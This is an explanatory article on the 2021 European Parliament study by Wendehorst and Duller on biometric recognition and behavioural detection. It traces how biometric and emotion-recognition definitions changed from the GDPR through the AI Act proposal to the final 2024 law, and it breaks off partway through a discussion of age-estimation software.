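# The European Parliament study "Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection" (2021)

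## What the study is and which rules it examined

*Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection* (2021) is a 105-page study that Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller wrote for the European Parliament. It examines biometric techniques, mainly their use in public spaces. The term covers a broad range of technical ways to process data about the human body and how it moves and behaves. The best-known example is facial recognition, which identifies people. Other techniques sort people into groups, such as age groups, or detect a condition such as fear, fatigue or an intention to commit a crime. According to Pingen's summary, *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection* (2021), public bodies and companies were increasingly using these techniques, for purposes as different as healthcare and policing.

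The study came out in August 2021, four months after the European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act, a general EU law on AI. Wendehorst and Duller asked whether that draft and existing law dealt properly with the ethical problems of biometric techniques, and they drafted amendments where they thought the rules did not.

### Authors and status

Wendehorst was a professor of civil law at the University of Vienna and president of the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model rules and comments on EU legislation. Duller was a legal researcher at the same university.

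The Parliament's Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and Constitutional Affairs, which obtains expert advice for committees, commissioned the study at the request of the Legal Affairs (JURI) and Petitions (PETI) committees. The Petitions committee handles complaints and requests from the public. One reason to treat biometrics separately from other uses of data, according to the official abstract reprinted by IEU Monitoring, is that a person cannot easily change a face or a fingerprint. The policy department published a follow-up briefing on 8 September 2021, and the legal news service JD Supra published a digest of its main recommendations.

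A study of this kind informs members of the Parliament but does not commit them to anything. In another study that summer, the European Parliament (2021) printed a notice that the authors are solely responsible for the content and that their opinions should not be taken as the Parliament's official position. Members could adopt, rewrite or ignore Wendehorst and Duller's amendments.

The Parliament also could not have enacted them alone. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then amend and adopt the draft through formal stages and informal bargaining. A Parliament briefing on the proposal, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes the Parliament and the Council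 as on an equal footing. It also lists the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee as provisionally responsible for the proposal, so neither of the committees that requested the study was in charge of the Parliament's text.

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper of 3 November, contains Italy's comments on the Commission's draft law. The draft defined an AI system as software, and Italy pointed out in one comment that some chips perform biometric recognition entirely in hardware. The Parliament and the Council adopted a much amended version of the law in 2024.

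### Biometric data in the GDPR

When Wendehorst and Duller wrote the study, the main EU rules on bodily data were in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that come from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the unique identification of that person. Its examples are facial images and fingerprint data.

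An ordinary photograph of a face is therefore not automatically biometric data, because nobody has yet processed it in the required way. Software produces biometric data when it measures the face and creates a template, a digital record stored for comparison with later images.

Article 9 forbids processing personal data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions and several other sensitive matters, with some exceptions. The ban covers biometric data only when someone processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. The most familiar exception is explicit consent. Another is for processing that EU or national law permits for reasons of substantial public interest, provided that the law is proportionate.

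Without a suitable national law, anyone who wants to scan a crowd would need valid consent from each person who walked past the camera, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call effectively impossible.

The two articles do not ask quite the same thing, though. Article 4(14) turns on what the data make possible, while Article 9 turns on what someone is using them for. Take a camera that estimates whether shoppers look bored. Its operator may well be handling personal data, and the GDPR's general rules then apply. But if the operator has no interest in who the shoppers are, the special protection for biometric data does not come into play. (Article 9 might still apply for another reason, for instance if the system revealed something about a shopper's health.)

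The police work under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Article 10 permits biometric identification where strictly necessary, subject to safeguards and a basis in law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that, in practice, authorities have found it easier to authorise facial recognition for policing than companies have found it to justify the same technology for their own interests.

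### The AI Act proposal

The European Commission published its draft Artificial Intelligence Act, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. It would ban a few practices, and "high-risk" systems would have to meet detailed requirements before they could be sold, as lifts and medical devices do. Some other systems would carry only a duty to inform people, and for the rest the Commission encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. Biometric techniques appeared at each of the first three levels.

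**The definitions.** Where the GDPR has a single definition relating to biometrics, the proposal had six, by the count in Bird & Bird's *Biometrics under the EU AI Act*. Four of them matter most here:

- *Biometric data* (Article 3(33)) repeated the GDPR's wording, including the condition about unique identification.
- An *emotion recognition system* (Article 3(34)) was an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data.
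- A *biometric categorisation system* (Article 3(35)) assigned people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. The Commission's examples ran from hair colour and tattoos to ethnic origin and sexual or political orientation.
- A *remote biometric identification system* (Article 3(36)) identified people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, when the user did not know beforehand whether a given person would be there.

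In this draft, "user" means the organisation operating the system, not the person in front of the camera. The remaining two definitions separate "real-time" remote identification systems, which capture, compare and identify without significant delay, from "post" systems, which identify people later from recorded material.

The second and third definitions both depend on the first, so under this wording, software that guesses a mood from signals too coarse to identify anybody is not an emotion recognition system. Wendehorst and Duller wanted to remove this dependence.

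Article 5(1)(d) prohibited the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. In the preamble, the European Commission reasoned that such systems can affect the private lives of a large part of the population, create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from joining demonstrations. It added that the systems produce results immediately, which leaves little chance to check a result before an officer relies on it.

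The ban covered only the use of live systems for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Police could still run facial recognition on recorded footage, such as video of a protest from the week before. Publicly accessible spaces were physical places, including shops, cinemas and stations as well as streets, but not offices, homes or anything online. Companies, and public authorities managing crowds or an epidemic, fell outside the ban and were subject to the GDPR instead. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the proposal's other prohibitions also covered selling the forbidden systems, while this one covered only their use. A European firm could therefore still sell foreign governments equipment that police in Europe could not lawfully use.

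There were also three exceptions. Police could use live identification where it was strictly necessary for:

- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- detecting, locating, identifying or prosecuting a perpetrator or suspect of a serious offence.

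For the last of these, the Commission used the list of 32 offences in the European Arrest Warrant law, but included only those with a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned.

Even when an exception applied, Article 5(2) required the police to weigh the harm likely to result if they did not use the system against the consequences for the rights of everyone it would scan. They also had to respect limits on time, place and the persons sought.

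Article 5(3) then required prior authorisation for "each individual use" from a court or an independent administrative authority. That body had to be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use was necessary and proportionate. In an urgent case, the police could start first and apply for authorisation during or after the operation. It remained unclear what counted as an individual use. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked whether one authorisation might cover a whole purpose, such as looking for every child on a missing-persons list. If so, a single authorisation could keep a camera network running for a long time. The draft did not expressly require anyone to publish the number of authorisations granted, which would have made it hard for outsiders to tell whether this was happening.

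Finally, Article 5(4) left the choice to the member states. Police could rely on an exception only if national law expressly provided for it and laid down detailed rules on requests, authorisation and supervision. A government could open all three exceptions, some of them or none. Where it did nothing, the ban applied in full. (Ireland and Denmark, which have special arrangements on EU justice policy, were wholly or partly outside these rules.)

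Annex III listed the high-risk uses. Its first point was headed "Biometric identification and categorisation of natural persons", as slides by the European Commission show. The only entry under that heading was remote biometric identification, both real-time and post. Categorisation had no entry of its own, although Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the Commission could have added one later without a new law.

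This entry reached much further than the ban because it also applied to private operators and recorded footage. The European Commission justified it on the grounds that inaccurate systems could produce biased results, particularly by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. A provider had to manage risks, use suitable training data, document the system and design it for human oversight. For remote identification, the system also had to log each period of use, the database it searched and the input that led to a match, and at least two people had to confirm an identification before anyone could act on it.

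In Annex III, the Commission treated emotion recognition as high-risk only in certain fields. It listed lie detectors and emotion-detecting tools used by the police and by migration and border authorities. Software for hiring or for grading students could also count as high-risk, whatever data it used.

The remaining rule, Article 52(2), required users of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them that the system was operating. It did not require those people's consent or give them a way to refuse. The only exemption was for categorisation systems permitted by law for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. Oddly, emotion recognition had no matching exemption, so a police force using an AI lie detector would have had to tell the suspect. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the requirements on categorisation were weak even without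 the exemption.

These provisions worked unevenly. In a shopping centre, for example, the AI Act proposal banned the police from comparing visitors' faces with a watch list as they came in, unless one of three exceptions applied, national law allowed its use and, except in an emergency, a judge or independent authority had given approval. The system itself also had to meet the high-risk requirements. If the centre's owner wanted to read the same visitors' emotions from their faces, a notice at the door could be enough under the proposal, though the owner still had to comply with the GDPR.

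Some difference in the rules is easy to defend, because a false match can lead to an arrest, while a wrong guess about a shopper's mood usually leads at worst to a badly chosen advertisement. But the duty to inform people under Article 52(2) was the same however serious the consequences. An insurer that used software to check a customer's voice for signs of dishonesty, then refused the claim, owed that customer the same short notice as a shop that guessed at moods to choose its advertisements.

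Wendehorst and Duller supported the proposal's general approach and, in Pingen's summary, considered it a step in the right direction. But they concluded that it did not address the ethical concerns about biometric techniques consistently, and that the legislators should amend it.

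## Identification, categorisation and detection: the ethical analysis

Wendehorst and Duller based their criticism of the proposal on an analysis of how biometric techniques affect people, starting with a broad definition. According to Digital Watch's *European Parliament publishes study on biometric profiling*, a biometric technique relies on "specific technical processing" of data about physical, physiological or behavioural aspects of the human body, including the body in motion. The GDPR uses the same phrase, but Wendehorst and Duller left out its requirement about unique identification, so their term also covers software that only sorts people by long-term characteristics or detects a condition.

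France's official rights watchdog, the Defender of Rights, uses a similarly broad definition in *Biometrics* (2021), which covers techniques for assessing people as well as recognising them.

A camera at an airport gate could feed three programs. The first compares travellers' faces with a watchlist of wanted people, which is biometric identification. The second estimates each traveller's age, sex and ethnic origin and assigns a risk group, which is biometric categorisation. The third looks for fear or hostile intent, which is biometric detection. All three can use the same picture, but the first produces a name, the second assigns a label that will probably still apply next year, and the third infers a state that may pass in a minute. Mistakes in identification are also easier to check than mistakes in detection, because a guard can compare a suspected match with a passport, but no document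 shows whether a traveller was hostile.

Automatic passport gates perform a simpler task than the watchlist program. They do what ALLAI (2023), a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, calls verification, or one-to-one matching, which compares a traveller's face only with that traveller's own stored image. Identification is one-to-many matching, which compares each face with every template in a database.

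### Weak, soft and combined biometrics

Wendehorst (2021), in *Biometric Technologies and the Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, a talk given two months after the study, described a growing use of "weak" and "soft" biometrics alongside "strong" ones. Strong traits, such as fingerprints, can reliably single out one person. Weak traits, such as gait, are usually less reliable; new shoes or a sore knee can change how someone walks. Soft traits, such as age and sex, are shared by millions of people. Fairhurst, Li and Da Costa-Abreu, in *Predictive biometrics*, describe soft biometrics as more general information about a person that is not necessarily unique.

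(Press coverage muddled these terms. Biometric Update's *EU studies ethics of biometrics in public spaces* explained "weak" as "not protected by cryptography", but encryption concerns how someone stores data, not how distinctive a person's walk is.)

Many of the newer signals are behavioural. Wendehorst's examples of "second generation biometrics" include typing rhythm, mouse movements, gestures, voice and gait. A fingerprint scanner usually needs the person to touch it, whereas a camera can record someone's gait from across the street and a website can time keystrokes without the visitor noticing.

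The other trend is towards multimodal systems, which combine several kinds of signal. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (2019) explains that even a face-only system often performs better with additional information, such as soft traits or image quality. At the airport, an estimate of age and sex could help the watchlist program discard poor matches. The three groups are therefore harder to separate in practice than in theory, because a real system can use the output of one as input to another.

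### The case against each technique

For identification, Wendehorst and Duller placed the main ethical problem in enrolment, the step in which someone creates and stores a template. Their argument, as Pingen and the study's abstract report it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Enrolment turns unique features of a person's body into digital data, a process they called the "datafication of humans".
2. The person cannot easily change those features.
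3. Whoever holds the template can therefore keep recognising the person, who has no means of escape.
4. Templates can end up in anyone's hands, so the person cannot know who will have this power in future.

On this view, storing the template interferes with autonomy and dignity even if the software never finds a match. At the airport, this harm falls on the people on the watchlist. The camera also measures everyone else, but the operator keeps no lasting template of them if it deletes those measurements at once.

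The third step needs some qualification. Different products often store templates in incompatible formats, and an operator can store a deliberately distorted template that it can cancel and replace after a leak. But neither helps much with faces, because anyone who has a good photograph can use it to make a new template of the person's face. The argument is therefore strongest as a point about permanence, since people can't change their faces the way they can change a leaked password.

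Categorisation raises a different problem, since the airport can sort travellers into risk groups without keeping anyone's template. Somebody has to choose the groups, assume that their members have something relevant in common, and decide how to treat them. In Pingen's summary, the dangers are discrimination, stigma and inappropriate inferences, and categorisation can turn into standardised profiling or scoring. Suppose the airport has decided to search young men of a particular ethnic origin more often. The searches would be discriminatory even if the program estimated every traveller's age, sex and origin correctly.

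The researcher Emilio Mordini supports this concern, although he suggested at a European Association for Biometrics seminar that the EU's ethical worries about biometrics might be excessive. Biometric Update's *EAB seminar plays down EU parliament’s biometrics ethics concerns* also reported a warning about categorisation at the seminar.

The objection to detection is that it intrudes on intimacy. A traveller can refuse to answer a guard's question but has much less control over a trembling voice or a frightened face. Software that analyses these signs could reveal fear, fatigue, illness or an intention that the traveller would have kept private. The traveller would lose the choice of what to disclose even if the airport did nothing with the result.

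Some evidence suggests that the public also distinguishes between these techniques. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* describes a nationally representative British survey of 662 people that found support for police use of identification systems, such as live facial recognition, but not of systems that infer things about people, such as polygraphs.

### Does it matter that the data come from the body?

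According to Digital Watch, the study's central finding is that most ethical issues with biometric data come from using the data rather than collecting them. Biometric Update similarly attributes discrimination and stigma in public spaces to deficiencies in particular systems and to how people interpret the data, rather than to biometric technology itself.

This fits the argument about categorisation well but the argument about enrolment badly, because the harm of enrolment begins when someone collects and stores the data. The abstract that IEU Monitoring reprinted also describes biometric techniques as tending to intrude into the body and "ultimately the human self", so its concern is not only with how they are used. The University of Vienna reported that when Wendehorst presented the study, the main concerns included data collection as well as mass surveillance, abuse and irresponsible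 decision-making. The most consistent reading is that most of the harm comes from use, with enrolment as the main exception.

Age estimation is a hard case for the claim. An online shop might refuse credit to customers it believes are over 70, using software that estimates their age from either a webcam picture or past purchases. Either way, a 72-year-old is refused, and a 60-year-old mistaken for 72 has the same complaint. If the wrong is refusing people credit because of their age, using their face to estimate it adds nothing to that wrong. Purchases may even reveal more about a person's private life than most faces do, since they can include a pregnancy test or a diabetes treatment.

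But the two versions differ in how the shop collects the data, before it makes any decision. A customer can pay in cash or buy certain things elsewhere, but can't easily hide their face. If the shop put its camera in the street, it could also estimate the ages of people who had never dealt with it, and someone could later turn the stored pictures into templates. The study's claim is therefore convincing for the refusal of credit, which is equally unfair in both versions, but less so for the collection of the data, which is harder to avoid when the data come from the body.

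Companies that sell age checks distinguish between estimation, which usually relies on a face or another bodily feature, and inference, which relies on other facts about the person. Biometric Update's *Age assurance community sets new goals with standard published and use exploding* reports that the draft communiqué for a 2026 industry summit lists both alongside age verification. That does not settle whether the law should treat them alike.

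### Surveillance at scale

Many critics thought that focusing on use missed what happens when identification becomes common. The Commission had already justified its ban on live identification by the police partly on the grounds that it can deter people from demonstrating. Cameras could also keep people away from a clinic or a place of worship, even if the operator has a good purpose and never misuses a match.

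In October 2021, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, an alliance of green and regionalist parties, published its own study, *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU Member states* (Ragazzi, Mendos Kuskonmaz and colleagues, 2021). It surveyed how public and private bodies were using remote biometric identification and examined when this could become mass surveillance. ActuIA reported from the study that police in 11 EU countries, including France, Germany and Italy, were using facial recognition to identify people after the event in criminal investigations, and that eight more countries would probably follow. The group, which wanted a ban, said in a press release reprinted by Statewatch (2021) that government agencies had ignored or fought warnings from data protection authorities.

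Another study published by Greens/EFA makes the objection more directly. It counts technologies that use biometric identifiers as mass surveillance technologies if they are likely to enable mass surveillance, even when nobody installed them for that purpose.

Wendehorst and Duller's abstract treats large-scale surveillance as a more general problem, separate from the issues specific to the body. There is a good reason for this, since a government that tracked everyone's phone could deter people from a protest just as effectively without measuring anyone's face. Deterrence also depends partly on how the data is used. People stay away because of what they think will happen to them, so strict limits on searches and storage might reassure them.

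The second part of that answer is weaker than the first. Someone walking past a camera cannot tell whether it is searching for one missing child or recording everyone at a march, and the operator may be able to switch between the two with a software update. Legal limits reassure only people who know about them and trust the authorities to obey them. Ragazzi and colleagues set out to provide an overview of current practice, so their work is better evidence of how far the technology had spread than of how many people it deterred from protesting. But the objection does not depend on a large number, because a democracy has reason to worry if even a few people give up protesting because they expect a camera to identify them.

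### Can software read emotions from a face?

Another objection is to the technique itself. If a face does not reliably show what a person feels, emotion recognition is unsound no matter who uses it or why.

Emotion recognition software typically measures movements of the face, such as a raised lip corner, and assigns a combination of them to a category such as anger. The user then assumes that a person who shows anger feels it. Researchers have found problems with each step.

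*Measuring movements.* In *More than just smiling*, a recent study of positive emotions, researchers compared the program FaceReader with human coders. The coders used the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression down into small movements called action units. For each action unit, the researchers calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where recall is the share of human-coded movements that the program found, and precision is the share of its detections that the human coders confirmed. They accepted a score of 0.65 or more. If precision and recall are equal, a program can reach that score even though about a third of its detections are wrong. FaceReader passed on only 10 of 25 action units, and the researchers dropped the other 15 from their analysis. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* cites validation studies with better results,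 so performance probably depends a good deal on the software, the lighting and the movements in question.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* used photographs of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios. Participants rated how strongly each scenario evoked 13 categories of emotion, and the researchers coded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise corresponded to particular facial configurations with moderate reliability and specificity, while anger, probably the category closest to hostile intent, did not. Another group of participants judged the photographs differently depending on whether they could also see the scenario.

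Culture also matters to how people read emotions in faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies with the Hadza, semi-nomadic hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, which found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in the same faces. Some emotions may also have no distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples.

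The training data can add further error. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* notes that labels commonly name the emotion that a film clip or other stimulus was meant to provoke. If someone watches an amusing scene and feels disgust, the recording may still be labelled "amusement", and software trained on it will learn the wrong emotion.

*From seeing to showing* reviews the neuroscience studies that directly examined how people produce facial expressions while experiencing an emotion. For social reasons, people sometimes showed expressions that differed from, or even contradicted, what they felt. Parts of the brain involved in control appeared to regulate expressions even without people's awareness. The same stimulus produced different expressions in different people, and in the same person on different occasions. There were only a few such studies, so these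 findings are tendencies rather than settled results, but they all count against assuming that an expression directly shows what a person feels.

Other evidence suggests that faces do carry information about emotion. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between emotional experiences. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* cites findings that subtle muscle activity varies with emotional processing even when there is no obvious expression. However, patterns found across tens of thousands of videos may still be a poor guide to what an individual traveller feels.

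Tests of commercial software do not always address this gap. In *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026) assessed a program for use in health care by having healthy participants make positive, negative and neutral expressions. A program could classify all of these expressions correctly without being able to detect what anyone feels. *Clustering Analysis of Emotional Expression, Personality Traits, and Psychological Symptoms*, which also relies on such software, acknowledges that it captures expressed rather than felt emotion. The researchers had adapted their model to Chinese faces and had not validated it for other ethnic groups, whereas an airport would need software that worked for everyone.

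Hostile intent is even harder to detect because it is rare. Suppose one traveller in 100,000 intends harm, and a program flags 90% of such people and only 1% of everyone else. That would be far better than the evidence on faces gives reason to expect. Among 100,000 travellers, the program would flag about 1,000 innocent people and probably the one dangerous person.

Wendehorst and Duller could reply that relying on an unsound test is itself an irresponsible use. That is true, but it concedes most of the objection, because if a technique cannot support any decision, no conditions can make its use responsible. A better reply is that detection covers many different inferences. Drooping eyelids are a much more direct sign of a tired driver than a frown is of a hostile passenger, so each inference needs its own evidence. On current evidence, the objection holds against reading hostile intent from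 a face but not against biometric detection as a whole.

The objection that emotion recognition is inaccurate is also in tension with the argument from intimacy. Software that mistakes a fear of flying for a plan to attack produces a false accusation without exposing the traveller's intentions. More accurate software would produce fewer false accusations but reveal more of what people want to keep to themselves. Someone who opposes emotion recognition only because it doesn't work would have to accept a version that did, but Wendehorst and Duller's objection from intimacy would be stronger against that version.

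### The two institutes' project

In October 2024, the American Law Institute announced in *ALI and ELI Launch Project on Ethical and Legal Implications* (2024) that it and the European Law Institute are drafting *Principles for the Governance of Biometrics* to guide lawmakers. Nita Farahany of Duke University, who leads the drafting for the American side, said the project might consider whether data from the body are ethically distinct from other sensitive data. She gave two possible reasons for treating them differently, their connection to the body and their potential to reveal information involuntarily. The European Law Institute's *ALI-ELI Project on Principles for the Governance of Biometrics* lists the scientific validity of inferences from biometric data among the project's key topics.

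The project is unfinished. In June 2025, Leiden University's *Gianclaudio Malgieri Appointed Co-Rapporteur for International Project on Biometrics Governance* (2025) said that it would last two years and end with a book, which points to 2027. The American Law Institute's *Principles for the Governance of Biometrics* announced an online meeting of advisers and members for 20 April 2026, with a draft to follow. The European Law Institute's council met a month before that date and discussed nine other projects and proposals, according to its *Draft Minutes of the ELI Council Meeting* (2026). The American Law Institute lists Wendehorst among the project's participants and shares the drafts only with them and its members.

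## Which bodily data the law should cover

Wendehorst and Duller's concept of a biometric technique was broader than the terms of the AI Act proposal, and it covered some systems that those terms did not. For example, a call centre might use software to detect when a customer is getting angry, so that it can pass the call to a more experienced agent. The software keeps only measurements of how loudly and quickly the caller speaks. These measurements might reveal anger, but too many people share them for anyone to work out who is calling.

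### The gap in the draft definitions

The proposal's definitions covered only data that could uniquely identify someone, so the call centre's software would probably not have counted as an emotion recognition system, and the company would not have had to tell callers about it.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, raised the same problem in its response to a Commission consultation in August 2021, the month the study came out. Its *Here's how to fix the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the example of galvanic skin response, a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Software can use this data to infer emotion, but the data arguably cannot identify anyone, so a provider could argue that the law did not apply.

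A recording of a voice can identify the caller, but the GDPR's definition concerns the data that result from technical processing, which here are two numbers. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2022) explain in *Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use* that a classification system captures a trait, extracts features from the sample and uses a trained model to assign a label, without needing to enrol the person. They add that under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, features extracted for a purpose other than identification should not identify the person. A company that followed this principle carefully would therefore have been more likely to escape the AI Act proposal's rules on emotion recognition.

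Providers could not always be sure of avoiding the draft's rules, because a combination of soft traits can sometimes identify someone. This hardly counts in the draft's favour, since whether callers had to be told about the software would have depended on how easily it could tell them apart, which has little to do with the harm of reading their emotions.

The special protection in Article 9 of the GDPR would not have filled the gap. In *EU law and emotion data*, Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) consider a very similar program, which advises an agent to show more empathy because the customer seems angry, and conclude that it falls outside Article 9. The article does cover heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance, because they count as health data. A wristband that inferred anger from someone's pulse would therefore face stricter data protection rules than software that inferred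 it from their voice.

### The study's remedy

Wendehorst and Duller proposed three connected changes:

- A new category, *biometrics-based data*, would cover data about the body and its behaviour whether or not they could identify anyone.
- A definition of *biometric inference* would cover conclusions about a person drawn from bodily or behavioural data.
- The definitions of emotion recognition and categorisation systems would no longer depend on the GDPR's term.

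The first and third changes would extend the law to cover the call centre's software. They would also leave the GDPR's narrower definition available for identification, where it makes sense to ask whether data can identify someone.

The definition of biometric inference covers the software's output. Suppose the call centre deletes its voice measurements and writes "angry" in the customer's file. That word is no longer a bodily signal, but it may affect how the company treats the customer for years. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga point out that information about emotions is never a special category under the GDPR in its own right, even when the data used to infer it are. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers that inferences about sensitive characteristics may themselves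 fall under Article 9. A note of someone's inferred ethnic origin could therefore have special protection, while a note of their anger would not. A legal definition of biometric inference would let legislators set limits on such conclusions directly, as the study also proposed.

### From the Parliament's text to the AI Act

On 14 June 2023, the Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial intelligence act*. Article 3(33a) introduced "biometric-based data", defined as "data resulting from specific technical processing relating to physical, physiological or behavioural signals". The preamble gave examples including facial expressions, pulse, voice, keystrokes and gait, and stated that such data "may or may not" allow identification.

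The Parliament also widened the definition of an emotion recognition system to cover systems that use either biometric or biometric-based data and aim to detect "emotions, thoughts, states of mind or intentions of individuals or groups". It expanded the definition of biometric categorisation to include inferences, as *Biometrics under the EU AI Act* notes, and did not define biometric inference separately.

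The new term closely resembles the study's, but the Parliament may not have taken it from there, because campaigners were using it too. Access Now and four other organisations proposed a category of "biometrics-based data" in *Amendments to the AI Act's treatment of biometric categorisation* (2022). Access Now's updated version, *Joint civil society amendments to the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), gave its definition the same number, 33a, and did not cite the study. The Parliament could have drawn on the study, the campaigners or both, and the campaigners may themselves have borrowed the term.

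In November 2022, the Council instead kept the term "biometric data" and removed the requirement about unique identification. *AI Act's ripple effect on biometric data* (Sumer, Menéndez González and colleagues, 2024) compares the successive versions and shows that the final law uses the Council's wording. Article 3(34) of the AI Act defines biometric data as "personal data resulting from specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, with facial images and fingerprint data as examples. The AI Act thus largely closed the gap that Wendehorst and Duller had found, but without their new category.

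The definitions of the systems also changed. Article 3(39) covers AI systems for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the final text omits the Parliament's references to thoughts, states of mind and groups. Article 3(40) covers systems that assign people to categories using biometric data, but excludes a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. *EU biometric data regulation* (Kindt, 2025) gives the example of a filter on an online marketplace that lets shoppers preview a product on their own face or body.

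The table compares the call centre's voice software with a program that infers customers' anger only from the words they type in an online chat.

| Text | Data on which the system must rely | Anger from the coarse voice signal | Anger from typed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act proposal, 2021 | Biometric data that can identify someone uniquely | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Wendehorst and Duller's amendments, 2021 | Biometrics-based data, identifying or not | Covered | Not covered |
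| Parliament's text, 2023 | Biometric or biometric-based data | Covered | Not covered |
| AI Act, 2024 | Biometric data, with no requirement of unique identification | Covered if the data are personal | Not covered |

The condition in the last row matters because the Parliament's definition said "data" where the AI Act says "personal data". Data are personal if they relate to someone who is identifiable by any realistic means, such as an account number, so the call centre's measurements qualify. It is less clear whether an advertising screen processes personal data. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga describe a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London that chose advertisements by the age, gender and mood of people nearby. Companies usually argue that such systems store only anonymous data, and some data protection authorities seem to agree. If they are right, a similar billboard in Vienna would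 not process biometric data under the AI Act, and nobody would have to tell passers-by that it was reading their mood. The counterargument is that a camera image of a face is personal data even if the system deletes it within a second. This dispute would not have mattered under the Parliament's definition, which did not require the data to be personal.

### How far the AI Act's definition reaches

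The AI Act's preamble makes its definition of biometric data less clear. According to the text in DATUREX's *Recital 14* (2024), biometric data should be interpreted "in light of" the GDPR's definition, which still has the identification requirement. A provider could argue that this restores the requirement, but the argument is weak because recitals are not in principle legally binding and the legislators had removed the requirement from the article itself. The recital also mentions categorisation and emotion recognition as possible uses of biometric data, and neither requires identifying anyone.

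The Commission read the definition broadly in its guidelines on prohibited AI practices, issued on 4 February 2025. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), they treat keystrokes and body posture as behavioural biometrics but exclude written text. They also distinguish expressions from emotions, so software infers an emotion if it concludes that a job candidate is happy but not if it only reports that the candidate is smiling. The guidelines are not binding, as HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* notes, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

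On this reading, the chat program falls outside the definition if it analyzes only a customer's words, but not if it also infers anger from their typing rhythm. This makes some sense, since people choose their words more freely than their typing rhythm. But the result may be the same for the customer, because an angry message and an angry voice can both lead the company to mark someone as difficult.

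The distinction between voice and text can also be hard to apply within a single call. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on emotion recognition prohibition under EU AI Act* explains that audio analysis may use what a person says as well as tone, volume and pitch. The call centre could stop measuring those vocal features, transcribe the conversation and look for angry words instead. It would still process the voice to produce the transcript, but it would infer emotion from the text. If the transcript counts as written text, the company could avoid the rules on emotion recognition by changing the software's input, much as it could have done under the 2021 draft.

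The AI Act's preamble, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 18*, also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition. This exclusion covers systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Wendehorst and Duller, by contrast, included fatigue and illness in their notion of biometric detection. A camera that judges whether a driver is tired may well therefore process biometric data under the AI Act without being an emotion recognition system.

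Legal scholars have mostly objected to the coexistence of two definitions. Sumer and colleagues consider the AI Act's definition logical and better for protecting fundamental rights, but warn that it may cause confusion when read alongside the GDPR's. A company that analyses facial images for emotion could be processing biometric data under one law but not the other. Sumer and colleagues recommend dedicated legislation with a harmonised definition. Kindt treats the GDPR as an additional layer that continues to apply alongside the AI Act. This is workable, but companies must apply both definitions to the same images.

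Wendehorst and Duller's separate category would have avoided this problem, because "biometric data" could have kept one meaning in both laws. Developers would have had to learn another term, a complaint Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga made about the Parliament's version. But an unfamiliar term is probably less likely to mislead people than a familiar one with two meanings.

### Does age estimation process biometric data?

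The two definitions matter in a recent dispute about software that estimates age from a face. Marshalkin (2026) argues in *Position* that such software does not process biometric data, because the data it creates cannot identify anyone. Marshalkin works for Sumsub, which develops an age estimator.

An age estimator turns a photograph into a series of internal numerical representations and then outputs an age. Marshalkin took those representations from 14 models, including age estimators, other vision models and a face recognition system for comparison, and tested whether they could show that two photographs were of the same person. The test used two error rates:

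- The *false match rate* is the share of pairs showing different people that the model accepts as the same person.
- The *false non-match rate* is the share of pairs showing the same person that the model rejects.

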